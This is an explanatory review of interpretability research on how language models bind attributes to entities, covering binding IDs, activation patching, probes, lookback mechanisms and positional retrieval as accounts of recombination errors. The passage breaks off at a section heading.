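# Attribute binding errors in language and vision-language models, and whether they explain a distinct class of false outputs

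## What binding is, what counts as a binding error, and how it is studied

Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. The term comes from neuroscience and psychology, and researchers now also use it for artificial neural networks. An entity is the thing being described, such as a person, a box or a shape, and an attribute is what the input says about it, such as a home city, the contents of the box or a colour. To answer "Where does Bob live?" after reading "Ann lives in Paris, Bob lives in Bangkok", a reader must remember which person goes with which city, as well as the names themselves. Language models, which produce text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time, face the same task. So do vision-language models, which describe pictures in words or generate pictures from descriptions. A system that loses the pairing may combine parts of the two true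 statements into a false one and answer that Bob lives in Paris.

Suppose one picture contains a red square and a blue circle, and another contains a blue square and a red circle. Both pictures have the same list of features: red, blue, square, circle. A system that keeps only this list cannot tell the pictures apart, and no later stage of processing can recover the difference. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) makes the same point with a red apple and a green pear, and traces it back to Rosenblatt's 1961 work on early neural networks.

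One solution would be to give every combination its own internal pattern, one for red squares and another for red circles. Under this conjunctive code, the two pictures produce different patterns. But ten colours and ten shapes need a hundred patterns, and a combination that never came up in training has none. A compositional code has one pattern for each feature, so "red" has the same pattern whatever happens to be red, and twenty patterns cover all hundred combinations. However, these patterns alone don't show which colour goes with which shape. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) argue in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* that sharing parts in this way both helps a system generalise and exposes it to interference when it has to handle several objects at once. On that view, a network that makes binding errors must have a compositional code.

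In language, the problem arises whenever a text mentions two things of the same kind. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, use a passage that places Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then ask for Bob's city. Answering requires two pieces of information. The model stores the fact that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand in its weights, the numbers fixed by training. But the link between Bob and Thailand was invented for the prompt, so it can exist only in the activations, the temporary numbers the model computes while processing that input.

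### Kinds of error

A binding error is a wrong answer that gives an entity an attribute which the input assigns to another entity. It is a type of recombination error, which is a false statement that joins parts of different true facts from the input or from training. If a model with no text to consult answers that Marie Curie was born in Ulm, it has joined Curie to Albert Einstein's birthplace. That is a recombination error but not a binding error, because the input contained neither fact. A fabrication is a false output whose content belongs to no relevant fact in the input or in training. "Bob lives in Oslo" would be a fabrication if no relevant fact mentioned Oslo. The definition specifies relevant facts because some people do live in Oslo, and a loose enough reading of "relevant" would turn every fabrication into a recombination error.

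People make a similar mistake, called an illusory conjunction, when they report features of different objects as belonging to one object. For example, someone shown a green square and a red circle might report a red square.

A binding error also requires that the input determine the correct pairing. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) describes language models that operate software such as calendars and email. The models never chose the wrong tool, but when using the email tool they sometimes selected the wrong Alex. If the prompt makes clear which Alex the user means, this is close to a binding error with practical consequences. In some of the document-deletion tasks, however, several old documents fitted the request equally well, and the models deleted one of them. The request did not determine a correct pairing, so the models' mistake was to delete a document without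 asking which one the user meant.

### The guessing baseline

A wrong answer can match another entity's attribute by chance, and how often this happens depends on the design of the test. For example, in *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models eight nouns, each paired with a different action word, then 64 random tokens as a distraction, and then a question about one of the nouns. The action words came from a pool of 25, and the researchers counted the one the model scored highest as its answer.

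One of the 25 options is correct. Of the other 24, seven belong to other entities in the prompt and 17 appear nowhere in it. A model that guessed at random would be right 4% of the time, and about 29% of its wrong answers (7 in 24) would look like binding errors. With *n* pairs in the prompt and *m* answer options, the share of wrong guesses that look like binding errors is (*n* − 1)/(*m* − 1). With two pairs and 25 options, that share is about 4%. If the only options are the answers from those two pairs, it is 100%, and the test cannot distinguish misbinding from guessing.

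Ravulapalli and colleagues do not sort the wrong answers by kind, so the counts in this example are invented. Out of 100 wrong answers on this task, 60 name another entity's word. Guessing alone would produce about 29 such answers, and ordinary sampling variation could raise that to about 38. Only the excess over the guessing baseline is evidence of misbinding, so 60 is good evidence and 35 would be hardly any. Not all 60 are real swaps, however. If every wrong answer is either a real swap or a random guess, there are about 44 swaps and 56 guesses, because 56 guesses would name another entity's word about 16 times by chance.

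Even the excess must be interpreted carefully, because models do not guess evenly. A model that retained the eight action words in the prompt but nothing about their pairing would pick one of the eight, be right one time in eight (12.5%), and name another entity's attribute in every mistake. This would be a binding failure by any standard, but the error count alone is not enough to tell whether a model formed a wrong pairing, formed none, or formed the right one and did not use it. Ravulapalli and colleagues use 12.5% as their stricter reference point. The smallest of their 16 models, Pythia-410M, answered 10.9% of questions correctly, which is well above 4% but no better than a model could do without any pairing.

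Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. *Slot Machines* (2026) tested models on sentences in which one word has to carry two bindings at once, and counted only answers that named one of two objects. It warns that a score of up to 75% on this test does not show that a model encoded both bindings, because a model that encoded only one per word would get half the questions right and, by guessing, half of the rest.

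### What happens inside a transformer

Counting answers shows that pairings go wrong, and finding out why requires a look inside the model. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, dozens of them in a large model. At each token position the model keeps a running vector that every layer reads and adds to, the residual stream. If *h*(0) is the starting vector, and *a* and *m* are what the two parts of each layer add, the vector after layer *L* is

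*h*(*L*) = *h*(0) + [*a*(1) + *m*(1)] + … + [*a*(*L*) + *m*(*L*)].

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and retains whatever a layer writes to it unless a later layer removes it.

The term *a* comes from attention, which moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head compares a "query" computed at the current token with a "key" computed at each token it can attend to, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to blend information from those tokens, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. Suppose a single head retrieves the answer at the end of "Where does Bob live?" With a weight of 0.9 on "Bangkok" and 0.1 on "Paris", the head adds mostly information about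 Bangkok. With equal weights, it adds information about both cities and no indication of which one is Bob's. Real models spread this retrieval over many heads and layers, but binding in context depends on this kind of selection.

Attention in a language model carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) points out that in "Tim loves tea", information about Tim can reach the token "tea", but information about tea cannot reach "Tim".

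The term *m* comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of methods for studying models' internals, associates these blocks with transforming features and retrieving stored facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Readout is the step that turns internal information into the chosen output.

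### Probes and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a model's internal activations. In the eight-pair task, Ravulapalli and colleagues trained a probe on the residual stream at the last token of the question to predict which of the 25 action words was correct. They fitted it on 200 trials, chose the best layer on another 200 and measured its accuracy on a further 200. Such a probe might succeed without detecting the pairing, for instance by detecting which words occur in the prompt or which came last. To test for this, the researchers held the eight pairs fixed and asked about each noun in turn. A probe that detects only presence or recency gives the same answer every time and is right for one noun in eight. The probe did better than that on 15 of the 16 models, so it was detecting something about the pairing.

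Probe results are still easy to overinterpret. A flexible enough classifier can learn to produce almost any label, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and a control task, in which the same probe is trained on randomly assigned labels and its accuracy is compared with its accuracy on the real ones. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is missing, since the probe may be too simple to extract it. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers of the model use it.

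Activation patching, also called interchange intervention, tests whether a model uses the information in its activations by copying activations from one run into another and observing the effect on the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. An experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting the activations at one place, such as the MLP output of a single layer, with the saved ones. If this shifts the model's scores from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks and affects the output. Repeating the test at every layer shows which layers carry such information. To study binding, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at Alice's country with those from a different passage. The model's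 answer about Alice changed to match that passage, while its answer about Bob stayed the same. From experiments like this, they inferred that models use binding IDs, internal tags shared by an entity and its attribute.

Copying activations from a run that gives the right answer into one that does not tests whether those activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying the other way tests whether they are necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one does not recover it, although damaging either breaks it. If either component can produce the answer alone, damaging one may change little because the other compensates. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, treats an unchanged output as a sign that the information is elsewhere, but in both of these cases the output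 can stay unchanged even when the patched component carries the information.

A patch also traces only what differs between the two prompts, so swapping the Louvre for the Colosseum reveals nothing about components that would respond in the same way to any landmark. Single patches are also limited as evidence for how a whole mechanism works. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one place at a time generally cannot reveal whether a patch's effect would stay the same if another component changed too. This is a reason to test combinations of patches, not to distrust every published result. When they ran such a test on a well-known pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model, the effect changed by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

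Probes and patching can disagree. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a small vision model to count black shapes. In its final layers, probes recovered the count from activations at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet patching those activations did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, but copying the activations of one shape from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from one to two. This was one small model on an artificial task, but it is enough to show that neither method can replace the other.

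### Four accounts of the errors

Researchers have proposed four explanations for why models join the wrong parts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues find that models retrieve an attribute partly by its position in the list, and that this positional signal becomes less precise in the middle of long lists, so they can return a neighbour's attribute instead. Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to interference between objects that share features and therefore draw on the same internal resources. Ravulapalli and colleagues present evidence that a model can represent the correct pair and still give another answer, because the readout does not use that representation. The fourth explanation, known as overshadowing, is that associations learned in training compete during recall, and a frequent one can suppress a rarer one that shares part of the prompt.

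## How language models mark which attribute belongs to which entity

Models usually match entities to attributes correctly in short lists, and most of what researchers know about binding comes from studying how models do this. The leading explanation is that they use binding IDs, which Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023. They tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, an open model from Meta, using passages like the one about Alice in France and Bob in Thailand.

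### The binding-ID hypothesis

As the model processes the passage, it gives each pair a tag that does not depend on the words in it, in effect "pair 1" and "pair 2". The activations at "Alice" hold the name and tag 1, and those at "France" hold the country and tag 1. "Bob" and "Thailand" get tag 2 in the same way. When the question mentions Bob, the model recovers tag 2 and retrieves the country with that tag, so the activations at "Thailand" don't have to identify Bob.

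A simple way to hold content and tag in one vector is to add them. For an entity *e* and an attribute *a* in pair *k*, the hypothesis is

activation at the entity = *f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*)

activation at the attribute = *g*(*a*) + *c*(*k*)

where *f*(*e*) and *g*(*a*) represent the content, and *b*(*k*) and *c*(*k*) represent the tag. The vectors *b*(2) and *c*(2) may look nothing alike. What Bob and Thailand share is the number 2, and later layers have to recognise that *b*(2) and *c*(2) go together. This is a compositional code in which the tag supplies the missing link.

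If the activations at a token hold only content and a tag, they should work equally well in another passage. Feng and Steinhardt call this factorizability. Replacing Alice's country, as described earlier, was one test. In another, they replaced the activations for both Alice and her country with those for a pair from a different passage. LLaMA-30B then answered correctly about the new person but scored the candidate answers about equally when asked about Alice. In these tests, they froze the activations at the later tokens of the passage so that a replacement could not affect the answer by altering the other pair.

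LLaMA-30B does not seem to pair names with countries by position, for example by picking the country nearest to "Bob". LLaMA models apply position information at the attention step of every layer, so an experimenter can change a token's apparent position without changing its activations. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of two names until they had swapped places. If the model paired by position, its answers would have swapped too, but they hardly changed. Moving the countries slightly favoured whichever country appeared later, whoever the question was about, which reflects a general preference for recent words rather than a change in pairing.

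### Swapping the tags

The most direct test changes the tags without changing the content. The difference between *b*(1) and *b*(2) is easy to estimate, although neither can be measured separately. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the activations of second-listed names over 500 samples and subtracted the average for first-listed names. The names average out, leaving *b*(2) − *b*(1). Adding this difference to the first name and subtracting it from the second should exchange their tags. The same procedure works for the countries.

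The table gives the share of questions that LLaMA-30B answered in line with the original passage, after correcting for the model's general preference for some answers.

| What the researchers changed | Question about first person | Question about second person | Same change with random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 1.00 | – |
| Tags of the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
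| Tags of the names | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 and 1.00 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 and 1.00 |

The scoring compared only the two answers that belonged to the passage, so a model that had lost the pairing would have scored about 0.50. Scores near zero mean that the model almost always chose the other person's city, so the intervention reliably caused binding errors. In the last row, the second swap undid the first, as expected if all that matters is whether the tags match. If the added vectors had simply damaged the activations, two swaps should have been at least as harmful as one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size.

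The tags also carry over between tasks. In a test with three pairs, the researchers replaced the tag differences in the capitals task with differences they had measured in other tasks. Accuracy was 80% with tags from sentences about favourite foods and 71% with tags from coloured shapes, compared with 88% with the capitals task's own tags. Tags from sentences that list both people first and both countries afterwards gave 87%, so the tags do not simply mark words that share a clause. Random vectors gave 31%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Across the Pythia and LLaMA families, the swaps worked better in larger models.

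In an experiment on LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt gave two entity-attribute pairs artificial tags, made by mixing real ones in various proportions. When the tags were far apart, the model reliably distinguished the pairs, even with mixtures it would never have produced itself. When the tags were close together, its accuracy fell to about 50%. So a model can tag every item and still confuse two of them because their tags are too similar.

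### A task without tags

Models use other methods besides binding IDs. Feng and Steinhardt also tried a multiple-choice task in which the prompt assigns letters to two options, for example C to "Negative" and A to "Positive", and then gives a film review to classify. LLaMA-30B could not do this with the options first, so they used Tulu-13B, which has additional training on following instructions.

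The researchers took two prompts that differed only in which letter went with which option. They copied activations from one to the other at the end of each option word and at the space after it, where the text was identical in both prompts. This almost completely reversed the model's choice of letter. The copying would have changed nothing if those activations had held only the option and its tag, so they must already have contained the option's letter. The researchers call this direct binding. It is closer to a conjunctive code, because the letter and the option are stored in the same place and no tag has to connect them.

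It is unclear how far this result extends beyond one model and one unusual format. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, cites earlier work in which the attention heads that pick out the correct letter seem to encode its position in the list of options, which would be closer to a tag.

### The tag as a place in a list

In a list of separate pairs, "pair 2" is also the second pair, so the tag might only record order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) investigated this possibility in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. They gave Llama2-7B descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, then asked about one box. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the activations at the box's name in the question. In the middle layers, these activations were arranged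 along one direction in order from the first box to the seventh.

Moving along this direction changed the model's answer. In one example, Box Z held coffee, and the boxes after it held a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. Adding one step to the activations at "Box Z" made the model answer "stone". Two and three steps both gave "map", and four gave "string", skipping the coat. According to Dai and colleagues, the model repeated and skipped items because each place in the list occupies a range along the direction, so a step of fixed size can fall short of the next item's range or overshoot it.

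Dai and colleagues' result is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that position does not matter. Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of various lengths before the list, which shifted every word without changing the order of the boxes. The direction tracked a box's place in the list and showed almost no correlation with the number of words before it. Feng and Steinhardt moved the words only after the model had assigned the tags. A model can number items as it reads them and then rely on those numbers even if the items' apparent positions change.

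Dai and colleagues rewrote the passages so that objects and boxes appeared in the same order but with no stated relation between them, as in a text that mentions an apple in one place and Box E in another. The order numbers of objects and boxes still matched almost as well as before. The model apparently numbers things whether or not the text connects them, so something else must represent the relation.

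A single number is also not enough when each person has several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts of this kind with Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They could read two numbers from the activations at each attribute, one for the entity and one for the relation. When plotted by these numbers, the attributes formed a grid with one cell for each combination. Shifting either number by one raised the score of the attribute in the neighbouring cell and lowered that of the correct one. Disturbing the activations within the plane of the grid reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them in a random plane had little effect. An error in the entity number would give Jose's home as the city where Sean lives, which is a binding error. If the relation number were wrong instead,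 the answer would be the city where Jose was born, which is also false but is still one of Jose's attributes.

### Lookback

Dai and colleagues (2024) showed what the question's activations contain, but not how the model gets from them to the answer. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces the whole process in Llama-3-70B. In its stories, two characters in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink, and the model must say what one character believes a container holds.

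"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" describes a pattern called a lookback, in which the model makes two copies of a reference, such as a number marking the order in which an entity appeared. One copy, the address, stays at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, moves to the token where the model needs that information. The pointer produces the attention query and the address produces the key. When they match, the attention head copies the payload to the later token.

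Answering takes two lookbacks in a row. The order numbers of the character and the container lead to the order number of the right drink, and that number leads to the drink itself. The model's 80 layers divide up the work:

- In layers 20–34, the tokens for the characters and containers hold their own order numbers.
- By layers 33–38, copies of those numbers are at the token for the matching drink, next to the drink's own number.
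- In layers 34–52, the last token of the prompt holds the order number of the right drink.
- Between layers 52 and 56, the model exchanges this number for the name of the drink.

One experiment shows the difference between number and name. In the original story, the right answer is coffee, the second drink mentioned. In another story, it is tea, the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the other story into the original. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", but copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story and the right answer to neither. The activations copied between those layers must have encoded "the first drink" rather than a particular drink.

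In the same experiment, a wrong pointer produced a false answer even though every later step worked normally and retrieved a drink that was in the story. Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-405B. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes reliance on content-independent order information as a common finding in research on language models.

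### What happens when the facts change

A text may revise what it has said. Suppose that Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the text then says to swap the contents of R and S. A model could respond by rewriting its record of the boxes straight away. Alternatively, it could leave the original pairs as they are, remember that a swap took place, and apply it only when a question requires it. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, find evidence for the second method in Gemma and Llama models. In their formulation, a swap of pairs *i* and *j* adds a rule for converting tags,

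ρ(*i*) = *j*, ρ(*j*) = *i*, and ρ(*k*) = *k* for every other pair.

When asked about Box R, the model starts from tag 1. The rule changes this to tag 2, so the model retrieves the sock, which has had tag 2 from the beginning.

Two patching results support this account. Information about the sock travelled from its first mention to the end of the prompt without passing through the boxes' names after the swap. Oh and Demberg also copied activations from a prompt with a different arrangement, either at the full stop after the swap instruction or at the colon where the answer begins. Patching at the full stop affected mainly the box in the question, while patching at the colon had a stronger effect that covered all three boxes. If the model had worked out the new contents of every box by the full stop, patching there should have changed its answers about all three. A complete record could still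 be spread over several tokens, and a patch at one token would miss it.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads responsible. In Gemma-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy when they disabled the others. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%, about the same as guessing among three objects. One group of these heads acts as a pointer to a position. When the researchers made this group attend to the positions that mattered in another prompt, the score of the object found there in the original prompt rose by 6.79, while the score of the other prompt's object rose by only 0.26.

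Oh and Demberg tested whether these heads match tags by adapting Feng and Steinhardt's swaps to the attention step. They changed the tag in the query, the tags in the keys, or both. If the heads match tags, either change alone should redirect attention to the other pair, and making both changes should leave it where it was. The table shows how often the most-attended pair changed.

| Model | Random change | Query only | Keys only | Both |
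|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | 6% | 47% | 31% | 12% |
| Gemma-12B | 8% | 4% | 14% | 8% |
| Llama-3B | 5% | 1% | 30% | 34% |
| Llama-8B | 12% | 6% | 36% | 27% |

Only Gemma-9B behaves as predicted. In Gemma-12B, the effects are barely larger than those of random changes. In the Llama models, changing the query has no effect, and the two changes do not cancel out when made together. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models share a strategy but implement it differently, and note that their method would miss tags that are not simple directions in the activations. The evidence that models postpone the update is fairly consistent, but the evidence that they carry it out by matching tags comes mostly from one model.

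*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about postponed updates using a different method. The researchers gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects. At the end of the prompt, probes could detect with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in the box the question was about, but probes for the location of objects across all the boxes stayed below 30%. The model passes order information for added objects through the same part of its activations as for the boxes' original contents.

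Models handle removal differently and less well, marking the object as removed without tying the mark to a box. This does no harm in the standard test, because each object exists only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that it would cause errors elsewhere and wrote new prompts to check. In one set, two boxes each held a pill and the text removed the pill from one of them. CodeLlama-13B left the pill out of the other box as well in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27%. Erasing the mark from the activations restored the missing pill in nearly three-quarters of these failures. The error is closely related to a binding error, because the model applies one box's removal to another. It is also one of the few errors that researchers predicted from the mechanism before observing it.

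### How training produces the tags

Something in training must favour binding IDs, because nobody programs them into a model. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The real sequences used arbitrary tokens and a new pairing each time, so a network could not succeed by memorising pairs. To test for binding IDs, Li and Webb replaced the average "first pair" component at the final word with the "second pair" one, or the reverse, and counted how often the answer changed to the other entity's attribute. They estimated these components on half of the entities and tested them on the other half.

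This flip rate was higher when the training data was more varied. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with larger vocabularies. It was also 100% when any token could serve as an entity or as an attribute, but 44% when each token had only one of these roles throughout training. Ordinary text is arguably closer to the single-role condition, because people's names seldom serve as attributes, so these percentages may not carry over to large models.

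High accuracy alone does not show that a network has developed such a mechanism. In a related task, Li and Webb's networks had to recognise whether a sequence followed the pattern ABA or ABB and complete another sequence with the same pattern. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, the networks reached 95% accuracy, but the corresponding flip rate was only 5%, which suggests that they relied on statistical regularities. Training for far longer, or on ten patterns instead of two, raised the flip rate.

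The architecture mattered much less. On the binding task, a network made only of MLP blocks, without attention, also reached a flip rate of 100%, so attention is not necessary for this signature of binding IDs. But the test changes only the tag on the question's side, and the task has just two pairs, so a network could pass with only an internal signal for "first" or "second". The test does not show that the attributes in the MLP network carry matching tags, whereas the double swap did show this for LLaMA-30B. Li and Webb say that how an MLP implements the mechanism remains an open question.

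Training data can also determine which kind of lookup a model uses. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on text that described up to eight coloured shapes, and it learned to retrieve answers almost entirely by position in the list. Its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2%. They then trained it on pictures of the shapes, where position in a sequence is a poor guide, before reintroducing the text. The model then matched the content of the question to the content of the list, and its accuracy on longer lists rose to 69.5%. This agrees with Li and Webb's finding that training data shapes the strategy, but Buzeta and colleagues call content matching "symbolic", while Li and Webb use the word for tags that ignore content.

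### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all of these experiments study cases in which the model binds attributes correctly. Prakash and colleagues used only the 80 stories per test that the model answered correctly, and LLaMA-30B was almost perfect on Feng and Steinhardt's main task. Researchers can cause a binding error by changing a tag or a pointer, but that does not prove that errors in ordinary use arise the same way.

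The texts are also far simpler than most of what models process: they follow fixed templates, and the answers are usually single tokens. In one task, Feng and Steinhardt used biographies about a sentence long as the attributes. Replacing the person's activations had the expected effect, but replacing those at the first token of the biography did not, because the information was spread over many tokens. How a model tags a whole phrase is still unclear. Patching also requires access to a model's activations, so the evidence comes from open models, many of them with fewer than 15 billion parameters, rather than the most capable commercial systems.

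Finally, these experiments used short lists. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs, Prakash and colleagues used two characters, and even the box experiments mostly stopped at seven boxes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that lookup by order explained models' behaviour well with two or three groups but much less well with seven.

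## The view that errors come from imprecise retrieval by position

If a model finds Bob's city by looking up "the second pair", it will make an error whenever it cannot distinguish the second position from the first or third. Most of the evidence that positions become harder to distinguish in longer lists comes from Gur-Arieh and colleagues. They also found two other ways in which models locate an item, neither of which has this problem. The positional account therefore has to explain when an imprecise position leads to a wrong answer even though the model has these other ways to locate the item.

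### Three ways to find an item

The researchers illustrate the three mechanisms with a pair of short prompts.

| Place in the list | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

The answer to the first question is "tea", and a model could reach it through any of three mechanisms. The positional mechanism uses Tim's position, the fourth group, to retrieve the drink or food from that group. The lexical mechanism uses the name "Tim" to find the group that contains it and retrieves the drink or food paired with that name. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer directly to the word "tea" in the list, after an earlier step has selected that word as the answer.

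A model needs something like the reflexive mechanism to answer "Who loves tea?" The activations at "Tim" can't contain information about the later word "tea", so searching for a person marked "tea" would find nobody. Instead, the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at the token "tea" in the list. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea" and follows it back to "Tim". Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by blocking attention from the word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6%. For questions that the lexical mechanism can answer, they blocked attention from the word in the question to every item in the list, and accuracy was still 90%.

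In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms give the same answer, so we can't tell from the answer which one the model used. To separate them, the researchers ran the model on the second prompt and saved the residual stream at the last token, in the last layer before the model retrieves an answer. At that point the vector describes what to look for but doesn't yet contain the word. They then copied it into the run on the first prompt. The copied vector refers to the second group, to Ann and to "pie", and each of these leads to a different answer in the first prompt.

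| What controls the answer | What the copied vector refers to | Answer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Positional mechanism | the second group | jam |
| Lexical mechanism | Ann | ale |
| Reflexive mechanism | the item "pie" | pie |
| Nothing in the copied vector | – | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because it is also the right answer to the second prompt, so a model might say it because the copied vector already contained the answer. The researchers therefore replaced "pie" in the second prompt with "cod", which appears nowhere in the first. If the vector had contained the answer, the model would have said "cod". It said "cod" only when they patched one layer later, after retrieval. The vector at the earlier layer therefore holds a pointer, which the model cannot use when the item it points to is missing.

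### How the index blurs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote ten tasks and tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The main experiments used lists of 20 groups, most of them with three entities each, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument. They ran all nine models on only two of the tasks, and only two of the models on all ten. The pattern was similar across the combinations they tested.

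When the copied vector referred to the first or last group, the model nearly always answered from that group. In the middle of the list, position determined only about 20% of the answers in Gemma-2-2B. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others. The reflexive mechanism contributed more when the question asked for the first item in a group, and the lexical mechanism contributed more when it asked for the last.

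Most of the answers that matched none of the three predictions were items close to the group that the positional mechanism pointed to, and they became rarer with distance. For example, a patch that referred to the ninth group might produce the item from the eighth or the eleventh. The 20% figure understates the influence of position because it counts only exact hits, while position also narrows many of the other answers to a region of the list.

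The imprecision depends mainly on how many groups there are. When the researchers padded shorter lists with filler to the length of the 20-group lists, the results hardly changed. Probes also support this. A classifier given the activations could easily identify the first and last groups, but it confused the middle ones with each other, and more so in longer lists.

### Combining the three signals

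To describe how the mechanisms work together, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted an equation that gives every group in the list a score:

*Y*(*i*) = *w*(pos) · N(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*(lex) · [*i* = *l*] + *w*(ref) · [*i* = *r*]

Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on group *p*, and its width σ changes along the list. The square brackets equal 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the score of one group, while the positional term raises the scores of group *p* and its neighbours. The *w* terms are weights, and the lexical and reflexive weights vary with the position each signal points to. The probability of each group is *e* raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of these values for all groups.

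Suppose a question concerns group 10 in a list of 20, so all three signals point there. The values here are invented: σ = 3, *w*(pos) = 30, *w*(lex) = 3 and *w*(ref) = 2. The bell curve is about 0.133 high at its centre, so position adds 30 × 0.133 = 3.99 to the score of group 10. It adds 3.77 to groups 9 and 11, 3.19 to groups 8 and 12, and almost nothing at the ends of the list. With position alone, group 10 contributes *e*^3.99 = 54 to a total of about 239, which gives it a probability of 23%. The other two terms raise its score to 8.99, so it contributes about 8,020 to a total of about 8,200 and its probability rises to 98%.

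| Signals available | Group 10 (correct) | Groups 9 and 11 together | All other groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| Position and reflexive | 68% | 15% | 17% |
| All three | 98% | 1% | 1% |

In this example, the positional signal is equally imprecise in every row. Whether it leads to errors depends on the strength of the other two signals.

The researchers estimated the real weights from patched runs of Gemma-2-2B on the music task. For each of the 8,000 combinations of *p*, *l* and *r*, they ran 150 patches and averaged the probabilities. They compared the equation's predictions with held-out averages, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions and 0 means no overlap. The table gives the mean over three kinds of question.

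| Version of the equation | Similarity to the model |
|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact positional index | 0.85 |
| Blurred position only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Uniform guess | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues emphasise that their equation scores 0.95, while what they call the prevailing view, in which models retrieve purely by position, scores 0.44. The 0.44 is for a version in which the positional index is always exact, and that version scores badly whenever the model spreads its probability over several groups. Allowing the index to be imprecise is enough to raise the score to 0.76. The same change raises the score for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.55, about the level of a uniform guess, to 0.83. This is good evidence that the index is imprecise, and it suggests that the older view was wrong mainly in treating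 it as exact.

The equation also simplifies by adding the three signals together, although the researchers observed that the signals can strengthen or suppress one another when they point to nearby groups. Because it describes averages, it cannot predict which individual prompts will fail. If the correct group averages 23% and each neighbour 18%, the model might be spreading probability across several groups on every prompt, or strongly favouring a single group that varies between prompts. The equation would fit equally well in both cases.

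### Filler text and the middle of long inputs

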